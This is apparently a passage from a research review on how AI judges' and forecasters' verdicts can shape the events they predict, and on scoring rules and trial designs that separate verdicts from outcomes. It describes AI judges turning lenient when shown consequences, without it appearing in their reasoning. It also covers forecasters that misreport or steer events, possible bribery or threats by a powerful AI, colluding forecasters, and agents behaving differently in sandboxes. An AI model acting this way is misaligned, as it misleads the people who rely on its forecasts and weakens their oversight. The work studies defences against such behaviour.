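The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest reported shift was on subtly harmful responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. A version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of these responses as unsafe under the neutral prompt, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release.

The typical shift was much smaller. The paper reports averages of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the different judges and warnings, but its detailed results average about 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard, the other safety dataset, where two of the three judges had almost no net shift. The paper also counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those with no change, but its detailed results show 46 falls, 10 ties and 16 rises. The comparisons aren't independent, since all three warnings share one neutral run, and an unusually strict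 neutral run would make the judge look lenient under all three.

Some of the leniency was an improvement, because the judges had wrongly marked roughly a tenth of the clearly safe HarmBench responses as unsafe, and most of the warnings reduced this error. The pattern doesn't look like careful reasoning about consequences, because the judges became more lenient when a high score meant release to millions, and a judge concerned about harm should have become stricter.

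According to Gupta and colleagues, none of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 chains of reasoning under the warnings mentioned the consequences, so reading them would not have revealed the bias. They searched for a list of words that included "consequence", "permanently" and "production". It would be surprising if none of these words appeared by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may have failed.

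The experiment is relevant to steering because it shows that a judge's verdict can depend on what the judge has read about the verdict's effects, as well as on the case. But the warnings were about what would happen to the model being assessed. Nobody told the judges that their own scores depended on what happened next, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI system will distort a verdict to make itself look accurate. The three judges were also open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models may behave differently.

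### AI forecasts that people act on

AI forecasts are now good enough for people to act on. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament on the platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark.

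Some people already trade on AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. That is the founder's own figure, and such profits would show that the forecasts were good or lucky, not that they had changed any event.

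Researchers usually test AI forecasters on events that have already happened, which the forecasters cannot influence, and try to keep later information from the model. This is quick, but Paleka and colleagues show that such information often leaks in, for example through search engines that return pages edited after the event. They recommend that researchers confirm their final results by having the system trade for profit on live markets. Live trading removes the leaks, but the forecaster could then affect the events it is forecasting.

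*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, and they lost between 16% and 31%. The paper states that the models' trades were too small to move market prices, which is plausible given their budgets, but it doesn't report measuring this. Moving prices would matter because the main score was the value of each account, with open positions valued at current prices. A model that pushed up the price of a contract it held would improve its score before the event happened.

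Larger markets offer some protection against steering. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when each trader has little weight in a market, the market's prediction is close to a fixed point, because no single trader gains much by shifting the outcome. This protection would weaken if many traders relied on the same AI model, since their trades would move together.

None of these evaluations establishes that an AI forecast changed the public event it predicted. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling AI forecasts among the risks that need research, but they give only a hypothetical example, in which a predicted recession frightens investors into causing one. Real cases could go unnoticed, because the record would show only a correct forecast. The closest documented case is the laboratory game described earlier, in which players increasingly behaved as an AI had predicted. The AI's method did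 not change during the game, so it had not learned to steer the players.

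## Can a scoring rule make honest forecasts pay when forecasts change events?

A scoring rule can reward honest forecasts even when those forecasts change events, but it has to use more than the forecast and the outcome. For example, some rules require people to sometimes act at random, and others require a second forecaster. Many also start by changing the question the forecaster answers.

### A separate forecast for each response

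*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the change with a simplified epidemic. A large outbreak is certain unless officials impose social distancing, which always prevents it. Officials impose distancing whenever the published chance of an outbreak is above 50%. As with the rule that blocked risky software releases, no single published number is right. But the forecaster can give a conditional forecast, which states a separate probability for each possible response. Here, the chance of an outbreak is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both figures are correct whatever the officials do after reading them.

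In symbols, conditioning works when

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action people take in response, and do(F) means that someone publishes forecast F. Once we know the action, the forecast makes no further difference.

This assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and that nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. The first assumption fails if the public reads the forecast and stays at home before officials decide anything. The second fails if officials act partly on hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen. Distancing after a mild forecast would then suggest that hospitals had reported bad news, so the chance of an outbreak after distancing would again depend on the forecast.

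Boeken and colleagues prove that the assumption is necessary if we know only which variables can influence which others. Whenever the assumption fails, some situation consistent with that knowledge has no correct forecast. The forecaster could account for the public's reaction by conditioning on it too, but each added condition leaves fewer cases for checking each forecast.

### A lie that nobody can check

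A forecaster may score higher by giving a false conditional forecast even when a correct one exists. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) shows this. Suppose a manager picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. The forecaster is scored by the Brier score, negated so that higher is better.

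If the forecaster reports honestly, the manager chooses A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the manager chooses B and the expected score rises to about −0.19. The forecaster's record looks good because the forecast for B was honest, and nobody can check the false forecast for A because A never went ahead.

Hudson gives a medical example in which an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%. If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care. If the unit asks for a forecast with and without extra care and picks the option with the lower predicted risk, the forecaster scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and something even higher with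 it. The patient again gets no extra care, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.09 instead of the −0.16 expected from honest forecasts.

Other common scoring rules have the same problem. Let G(q) again be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true probability is q. The manager wants the project with the highest q, but the forecaster wants the one with the highest G(q), and can often get it by understating the other projects' chances. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so G(q) = G(1 − q). If the rule also makes honesty the single best policy when forecasts don't affect decisions, G curves upwards and is lowest at 50%. Every such rule therefore gives a higher expected score for B than for A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule makes a single forecaster reliably honest if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

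Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that honesty about every action can be the single best policy only if the decision-maker has a nonzero probability of taking each action, whatever forecasts it receives. If an action has no chance of being taken, two sets of forecasts that differ only about that action always earn the same score.

Ordinary scoring rules can even reward false forecasts about the action people do take. Boeken and colleagues prove this for cases where we know nothing about how people respond to forecasts. Suppose a routine software release has a 10% risk of an outage and an experimental one has a 50% risk. The manager distrusts very low forecasts and ships the routine release only if its forecast is at least 20%. An honest forecaster reports 10% for the routine release, so the manager ships the experimental one and the forecaster's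 expected score is −0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for the routine release, twice its true risk, gets it shipped and has a better expected score of −0.10.

### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues solve the problem by having the decision-maker choose partly at random and then divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. This is inverse probability weighting applied to scores. If s(a) is the expected score of the forecast for action a, the expected total is

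Σ d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the manager takes the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a total score of about −0.44, with −0.25 from A and −0.19 from B. Reporting 20% for A lowers the expected total to about −0.53, whichever project the manager favours.

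The drawback is that the manager must sometimes choose the project that looks worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues admit that it is hard to believe real managers would do this, since they would rather hire the faster of two developers than choose at random. The payments also become very uneven, because the rule multiplies the score for an action with a 1% chance by 100. Suppose a forecast could earn at most $1 before weighting and the manager can afford to pay at most $20. Each project then needs at least a 5% chance of being chosen. With two projects, the manager can choose the better one 95% of the time, but with 20 projects the choice would be entirely random.

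Hudson adds that a person may not know exactly how likely they are to make a given choice, and that training an AI model on very unlikely actions would take enormous amounts of data.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random choice by asking forecasters to predict the decision-maker's own private evidence about each action. For example, a manager might run small tests of projects A and B and score the forecasts against the test results. The forecast for A can then be scored even if only B goes ahead. But the forecasts predict test results, so the manager still has to know or learn how well the tests predict success.

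### Paying with shares in the result

Another approach is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020) studies an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. It shows that paying for accuracy can reward the expert for recommending a bad action. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to end badly. On a version of the Brier score where 1 is perfect, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the certain failure.

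One proposal is to sell the expert shares in the recommended project at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, the first share costs one cent, and each further share costs a cent more than the last. If project A has a 50% chance of success, an expert who recommends it will buy 50 shares, because the next one would cost more than its expected value of 50 cents. The expected profit is about $12. If project B has a 25% chance, an expert who recommends it will buy 25 shares, for an expected profit of $3. The expert therefore recommends the project more likely to succeed, and the number of shares bought shows how likely the expert thinks success is.

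When there are more than two outcomes, paying the expert in shares reveals only the expected value of the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule that always rewards the best recommendation can also strictly reward honesty about anything else in the outcome forecast, such as the chance of a disaster. Any such reward would make the expert favour actions for which disaster is easy to predict.

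Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit when the decision-maker knows that the best action is better than any other by at least a certain amount. An accuracy bonus is then safe if it is always smaller than that amount. In the project example, where a success is worth 1, the gap in expected value is 0.25. If the accuracy bonus is at most 0.2, the forecaster can't make up for the worse project's lower expected value by predicting its outcome more accurately.

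A forecaster paid in shares still has a reason to influence events, but in the decision-maker's favour. This is safe only if the payment measures what the decision-maker really wants. Hudson objects that people often can't specify this in advance. If they report their satisfaction afterwards instead, a powerful AI system could gain by bribing or threatening them. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, because an expert who did so would profit from its failure.

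### Paying only for the error

Forecasters steer events to reduce the part of the Brier penalty that comes from unpredictability, so Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only the other part, the squared gap between the forecast and the event's probability once the forecast is made. For the start-up forecaster described earlier, the forecast that scores best under the Brier rule, 23.3%, has a squared gap of about 0.003. An honest forecast of 30% has a gap of zero, so it scores best under the new rule.

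Nobody knows the true probability, so the scorer has to estimate the error from several cases that received the same forecast. If f is the forecast and a share r of n cases had the outcome, the estimate is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term removes the part of the gap that chance would produce. Suppose the forecaster gives 20 similar start-ups a 30% chance of failure and eight of them fail. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/19, or about −0.003. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many batches equals the true squared error. This holds with as few as two cases per action, although small batches give noisy scores.

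The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If a recession makes all 20 start-ups fail or survive together, r is always 0 or 1, so the subtracted term is zero. The forecaster then receives the ordinary Brier penalty, which restores the full reward for steering.

This rule also doesn't lead to good decisions. A forecaster that talks the manager out of project A and forecasts B honestly has an error of zero, the same as one that is honest about both. The rule gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the forecast that saves Merton's bank to the one that ruins it. A forecaster that is unsure of the true probabilities can still gain by steering people towards the actions it understands best.

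### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and paying each one the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. With two, the first one's payment is

s(p₁, o) − s(p₂, o),

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the action taken, and o is the outcome. The payments always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the manager to an easier project, both scores improve equally and the gain cancels out. Each forecaster can then improve its payment only by being more accurate than its rival.

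The forecasters might still tell the same lie, so the way the manager combines their forecasts matters too. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker judges each action by the more favourable of its forecasts. Suppose both forecasters report 20% for A and 25% for B. The manager chooses B and both score zero. If either forecaster switched to the honest 50% for A, the manager would choose A. The honest forecaster would then score −0.25 − (−0.34) = 0.09 on average, and the other would lose the same amount.

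Exaggeration is also unstable. If both forecasters report 60% for B, the manager chooses B. If one of them switched to the honest 25%, the manager would still choose B because of the other's 60%, and the honest forecaster would gain about 0.12.

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It shows that whenever none of them can gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. The forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, but little reason to get small details right. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this result only with zero-sum payments, so developers are unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

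A manager who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the two. With three or more forecasters, averaging can let a shared lie persist because no single forecaster can change the decision. Hudson shows that occasionally leaving a random forecaster out of the average solves this. The method also works with long lists of detailed options. The detail matters because vague options let forecasters steer the outcome. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, for example, a forecaster can still influence what the diner orders. The decision-maker can narrow down 1,000 detailed options in about ten steps by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other.

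Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing each situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a decision-maker with random preferences acted on the forecasts. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models trained on their own score alone became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising.

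In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The version that compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model worked better than removing the reward for steering. However, the simulated decision-maker had some chance of choosing any action, so these experiments didn't directly test a manager who always takes the best action.

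The main weakness arises when one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose one knows nothing and reports 50% for every project, while the other knows the true probabilities, and the manager averages their reports. The ignorant forecaster always scores −0.25. If the informed one is honest, the manager chooses A and both score the same. If the informed one instead reports 20% for A, the averages are 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so the manager chooses B and the informed forecaster gains about 0.06.

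Chen, Kash and colleagues describe the same incentive in markets that pay experts for improving on earlier forecasts. Suppose a manager will hire one of two developers, and the market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn money only if the manager hires A, so the expert has a reason to make B look incompetent.

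Two copies of one AI model would have the same knowledge. But *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's account of the project, explains that each copy must then treat the other's report as fixed. If a copy reasons that the other will match whatever it reports, it expects a score of zero for any forecast and has no reason to be honest.

Zero-sum payments also can't deter two forecasters that lie together for some other purpose, because their combined payment is zero whatever they report. Hudson proves that groups trying to raise their own scores don't undermine the method and can even help expose a shared lie, but the proof doesn't cover forecasters that care which action people take. The method also doesn't restrain a forecaster that can influence the outcome by means other than its forecast. For example, a forecaster that had bet on the less popular candidate in an election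 could gain by bribing the favourite to drop out.

### Fines for misreporting

Fines for misreporting reduce the incentive to steer, but they don't remove it while the forecaster also earns an ordinary score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, assumes that an auditor is more likely to catch larger misreports. Under the Brier score, let the expected fine be k/2 times the squared misreport, let q be the probability without the forecast's influence, and let α be the strength of that influence. If the event drifts towards the forecast and the fine is large enough, the best-scoring forecast is

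q + α(2q − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 and 1. For the start-up, q is 0.3 and α is 0.2. Without fines, the formula gives the 23.3% found earlier. If k is 10, so that a misreport of ten percentage points costs 0.05 on average, the best forecast is 29.3%. If k is 100, it is 29.9%. No finite fine brings it to exactly 30%, because the fine for a very small lie is proportional to its square, while the gain from steering is proportional to the lie itself.

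Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount, so that the fine is the only incentive. But the auditor must then recognise a misreport, which is difficult when several forecasts look equally plausible. Chan also says it is unclear how anyone would fine an AI system.

The auditor in this model checks the forecast against the event's probability before publication, but publishing the forecast can change that probability. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, and supporters stay at home if they read that victory is nearly certain. In Chan's model of this effect, publishing 90% reduces the true chance to about 64%, but the auditor would still accept 90% as honest.

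### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring a forecast only if nobody has seen it. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions. A random draw occasionally hides its answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores the answer against the outcome. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. The oracle can earn a reward only from answers that can't influence people, so it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

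In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

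Forecasts of this kind are useful as warnings. For example, officials may want to know how bad an epidemic would be if nobody heeded the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want predictions of future risks to be self-defeating. But an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn needs a forecast that accounts for its own effect on those earnings.

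Hidden answers are useful for training only if someone tests them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns nothing from a hidden answer unless doctors try the treatment anyway. People also have to avoid asking another oracle the same question when an answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then forecast a world in which they act on the second one's answer. If the draw hides one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 scored forecasts takes about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the AI system uses for planning. People would then see every real answer, but they would have to trust the model to predict what would happen without the forecast.

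### What each method guarantees

These methods protect different things, even when their assumptions hold.

| Method | Accurate forecasts | Good decisions | Reward for influencing events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice with weighted scores | For every action | Usually, but bad actions keep some chance | None |
| Shares in the result | Only of the recommended action's expected value | Yes, if the payment measures what the decision-maker wants | Remains, in favour of whatever the shares pay for |
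| Paying only for the error | For the actions taken | No guarantee | None if the forecaster knows the true probabilities |
| Zero-sum scoring | For the best action | Yes, if the forecasters know the same things | None under the same condition |
| Fixed pay with audits | Of the probability before publication | No guarantee | None if the auditor can recognise misreports |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Of what would happen if nobody read them | No guarantee | None |

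A hospital choosing treatments mainly needs to choose well, so accurate forecasts about the treatment it picks are not enough. A newspaper that publishes election odds has no decision to make, so a rule that penalizes only error might be enough for it, if there were enough similar races to estimate the error.

Companies already commonly pay people with shares, but the evidence for the other methods comes from theory and simplified settings. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, ran simulations in which learning programs pooled private information to choose between actions. Boeken and colleagues tested their error estimates on synthetic data, and Chan calculated the best-scoring forecasts without training a forecaster.

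These rules are hard to apply beyond toy settings, partly because none of them can discourage steering while a forecaster trains only on past events. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson suggests adding many artificial training cases in which forecasts influence simple AI decision-makers. The model could then learn that steering doesn't improve its score, though it might learn this only for the artificial cases.

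## Which evaluation designs separate the verdict from the outcome?

Evaluators can also keep an ordinary score and control who sees a verdict or acts on it. The control they need depends on their question. They may ask whether the verdict was right about what would have happened without it, for example whether the flagged code change would have caused an incident if nobody had repaired it. Or they may ask whether acting on the verdict improved matters, for example whether the flags prevented enough incidents to justify the engineers' time.

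A warning's accuracy and its usefulness can differ. An overseer may correctly predict a death that no treatment could prevent, so the warning is useless. A false alarm can be useful if it leads an engineer to a different fault in the same file.

An overseer influences an outcome in three steps: it makes a verdict, someone sees the verdict, and someone acts on it. Evaluators can switch each step on or off separately.

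| Design | Make the verdict? | Show it? | Act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Yes | Yes | As users choose |
| Silent running | Yes | No | No |
| Random holdout | Optional for held-out cases | Not for held-out cases | Not for held-out cases |
| Randomised showing | Yes | For a random half | As users choose |
| Random release | Yes | Not for released cases | Not for a random share of flagged cases |

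Sealed test sets and planted cases don't need these switches, because someone knows the right answer in advance.

### Silent running

Silent running means recording an overseer's verdicts without showing them to anyone or acting on them. A team connects a fixed version of the overseer to live data, saves each verdict before the outcome is known, and later compares the two. The verdicts stay hidden from everyone who handles the case or records what happened, so they can't change the events, how people record them or which outcomes anyone observes.

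*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions as each child arrived. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. This matters because staff who see a prediction of a short stay might start planning an early discharge.

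Silent running doesn't remove the effect of actions people take on their own. Suppose a silent alert flags 100 patients who would all deteriorate without treatment, and doctors notice and treat 60 of them in time without seeing the alert. Only 40 deteriorate, so the alert's measured precision is 40%. That figure is correct for what happens without the alert, but it greatly understates how many of the flagged patients were in danger.

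The outcome measure can be a treatment decision. *The silent trial* (2022) tested a model for obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes the kidney swell, and counted patients as having the condition if they had surgery. The paper acknowledges that surgery also depends on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgment. The silent model couldn't influence those decisions, but its score still measured how well it agreed with surgeons as well as how well it detected a blockage.

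An older version of the overseer can also spoil the test if it stays in use, because doctors will already be treating the patients it flags.

Silent trials have no settled standard yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that they have received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical evaluation. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), that review found that terms and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidance, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that silent trials should be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

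### Holding out a random group

A silent run ends when the overseer goes live, but a random holdout can continue. The team withholds the verdicts for a random share of cases and handles those cases as it would without the overseer. It can use their outcomes to test the current version and train the next one. Liley and colleagues showed how retraining on affected outcomes distorts a risk score. They add that a random holdout also works like a clinical trial, since the team can compare the held-out group with everyone else.

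In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues present the most detailed study of how large a holdout should be. They warn against using patients who were scored but not treated as a ready-made holdout. A doctor who sees a high score and decides not to treat probably has a reason, so these patients are unlikely to be typical.

A larger holdout makes the next version more accurate but leaves more people without a score in the meantime. If the team holds out n of N people, the total cost is

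k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average harm to a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. In a simple case, k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the harm that would remain with unlimited training data and a measures how much a small training set hurts. The total is then lowest at

n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)).

For example, suppose a perfectly trained score would prevent one illness per 100 people, so k₁ − c = 0.01, and a = 1. In a population of 100,000, the best holdout is about 3,200 people, or 3.2%. In a population of 400,000, it is about 6,300, or 1.6%.

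Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Assuming 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, they estimated that the best holdout was 10,271 of 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases, so a team doesn't need to find the exact optimum. The paper advises erring on the large side, because harm can rise steeply when the holdout is too small.

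These figures are only a guide, because the researchers didn't have the score's original data and estimated its accuracy from synthetic records. On their figures, the holdout would lead to at most a few dozen extra cases of pre-eclampsia, out of more than 8,000 over the five years.

### Showing verdicts at random

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether verdicts help. The overseer judges every case, and a random draw decides whether anyone sees the verdict. Users respond as they normally would, and someone who doesn't know the result of the draw records the outcome.

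Suppose an alert flags 400 hospital patients, and the hospital shows the alerts for a random 200 and hides the rest. Sixty patients deteriorate in the hidden group and 40 in the shown group. The alert's precision is 60/200, or 30%, in the hidden group, where it could not affect care. Comparing the groups, showing the alerts prevented an estimated ten deteriorations per 100 flagged patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18. If the hospital scored only the alerts that doctors saw, it would report a precision of 20%, and a more helpful alert would score lower.

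For this reason, past records often can't settle the question. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (2026) used such records and simulated clinicians to test AI auditors of emergency triage scores. It acknowledges this limitation and suggests a blinded trial with several arms as the next step.

The hospital also has to log the alerts it hides, so that it can compare flagged patients whose alerts were shown with flagged patients whose alerts were hidden. If only 5% of patients trigger an alert, a benefit of ten percentage points among them is only half a point across all patients, and a trial that compares everyone will probably miss it.

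A trial that shows people verdicts measures the effect of seeing them, which isn't the same as the effect of following them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* mentions a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers with training programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool's recommendations, so the study could reveal little about how good those recommendations were.

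If users follow only some verdicts, evaluators can use the method for comparing strict and lenient judges to estimate the effect of acting on a verdict. Suppose doctors respond to half of the alerts they see, and the alerts they ignore have no effect. If the average benefit across all shown alerts is 10 points, the average benefit where doctors responded is 20 points.

### Meta's trial of AI-written fixes

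*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that reads a human reviewer's comment on a code change and drafts the fix. Meta's trial of the tool found a drawback that an uptake rate would not have shown. The tool writes fixes rather than verdicts, but the same trial design would work for an AI reviewer.

From October 17 to November 21, 2024, the company compared code changes with and without AI-written fixes. Changes with fixes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them. The time from publication to closure rose by 3.0%, which could have been chance. Reviews took longer when the screen displayed more AI fixes, even if nobody accepted or rejected them. Reviewers said they felt they had to check the AI's code before approving the change.

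Meta then collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen but still showed them to the code's author. In a second trial, from late November to December, review time was 0.42% longer with the fixes and viewing time was 1.24% longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Authors applied fixes for 10.7% of actionable comments in the first trial and 10.5% in the second, so the uptake rate did not reflect the burden on reviewers or its removal.

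The second result is weaker than the paper's description of a "safe user experience" suggests. Judging by the reported p-values, the 95% confidence interval for the change in review time runs from about −4% to +5%, so a slowdown almost as large as the first one is still possible. The drop from 5.5% to 0.42% could also be partly chance. The trials measured time but didn't test whether the fixes improved the code.

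Meta later gave two better models to all its engineers without a control group. Uptake rose to 16.1% and then 19.75%, and the company's monitoring showed no slowdown. Such before-and-after comparisons can mislead if something else changed in the same months.

### Clinical trials of AI alerts

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have found faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes two. A trial at a Thai hospital randomised clusters of patients and analysed 574 with sepsis. With the AI alert, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, although the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

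The other trial covered 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one hospital. It tested an early-warning flag in the patient's record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. With both in place, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the flag and how much to the pharmacist.

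Both analyses counted only patients with sepsis. An alert could prompt doctors to look for sepsis and diagnose milder cases, which would make the alert group look healthier. Comparing everyone who met the same criteria on arrival would avoid this.

According to the same review, two non-randomised sepsis studies also reported effects on deaths. Results from non-randomised studies are harder to interpret. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) found fewer cardiac arrests and deaths when ward staff used an AI alert, and worse outcomes where staff responded slowly. The slow responses may have caused the worse outcomes, but a short-staffed ward would also respond slowly and have worse outcomes for other reasons.

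A stepped-wedge trial gives stronger evidence without permanently denying anyone the alert. All wards or hospitals start without it and switch it on at different, randomly assigned dates. Evaluators compare sites that have the alert with sites that don't yet have it in the same month, which helps separate the alert's effect from changes over time. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes the plan for a trial of this kind, which will test a cardiac-arrest alert at several hospitals.

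Monitoring an alert's accuracy can't replace such trials. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a model can stay just as accurate but lose its benefit because clinicians have stopped responding to it.

### Releasing some flagged cases

When an overseer can block something, testing its verdicts against real outcomes requires letting some flagged cases through. The release gate described at the start flagged 170 of 1,000 code changes, and engineers repaired all of them, so its precision against incidents was 0%. Suppose the company picks 17 of the 170 at random and releases them unrepaired. It also hides the flags from the engineers who run the software, since they might watch flagged changes closely and withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

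Eight of the 17 released changes cause incidents. Each flagged change had a one in ten chance of release, so each incident counts as ten. This gives an estimate of 80 faulty changes among the 170 flagged, a precision of 47%, which matches the true figure. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 23% to 71%.

The company can also estimate recall. All 830 unflagged changes went live, and 20 of them caused incidents. The gate caught about 80 other faulty changes, so it caught about 80 of 100, or 80%. Because the 80 is an estimate, the plausible range for recall is about 66% to 86%.

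The 17 releases cause eight real failures. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many releases, 68, and cause about 32 failures. The company can reduce the damage by releasing more of the changes to internal tools and fewer of those to the payment system. It would then weight each change by its own chance of release, which works as long as none of these chances is zero.

Random release is unacceptable when a single failure is grave, even if failures are rare. To estimate the rate of harm to within about half its value either way, with 95% confidence, evaluators need to observe about 15 real harms, whether these come from 30 releases or 30,000. No company would accept that if each harm were a deleted customer database. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because 17 releases without any harm rule out only rates above about 16%.

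### Sandboxes and planted cases

Software teams can often test a blocked action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can do no real damage. They restore the copy to its state just before the block, let the action run and inspect the result. The test is safe, so they can run all 170 flagged changes instead of 17 and don't need to weight the results.

A sandbox copy will differ from the real system. Some faults appear only under the load of real users, and a harmful email sent in a sandbox reaches nobody. An AI agent that can tell it is in a copy may also behave differently. Evaluators could check how closely the sandbox matches the real system by releasing some low-risk changes and comparing the results in both.

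Evaluators can test an overseer without waiting for an outcome by planting known faults among ordinary cases. They record which faults the overseer flags, and remove them all before they can do harm. If the overseer catches 40 of 50 planted faults, its recall on faults of that kind is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Evaluators can check for false alarms in the same way by planting sound cases that look suspicious.

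Planted cases have exposed a serious weakness in AI judges without the delay and danger of waiting for patients to be harmed. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study that removed a fact from medical notes and tested eight judge designs. The judges were little better than chance at telling the altered note from the intact one, although they detected added or changed content well. Telling them to check for completeness didn't help, and requiring them to check each fact in the transcript against the note helped only partly.

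The result depends on which faults evaluators plant. Suppose the gate catches 95% of simple faults and 50% of subtle ones. If two-thirds of the planted faults are simple, measured recall is 80%. If two-thirds of real faults are subtle, recall in use is 65%. Evaluators can reduce this error by copying faults from real incidents, but incident records omit faults that nobody has noticed. Planted cases also can't measure precision in ordinary use, because the evaluators decide how many of the cases are bad.

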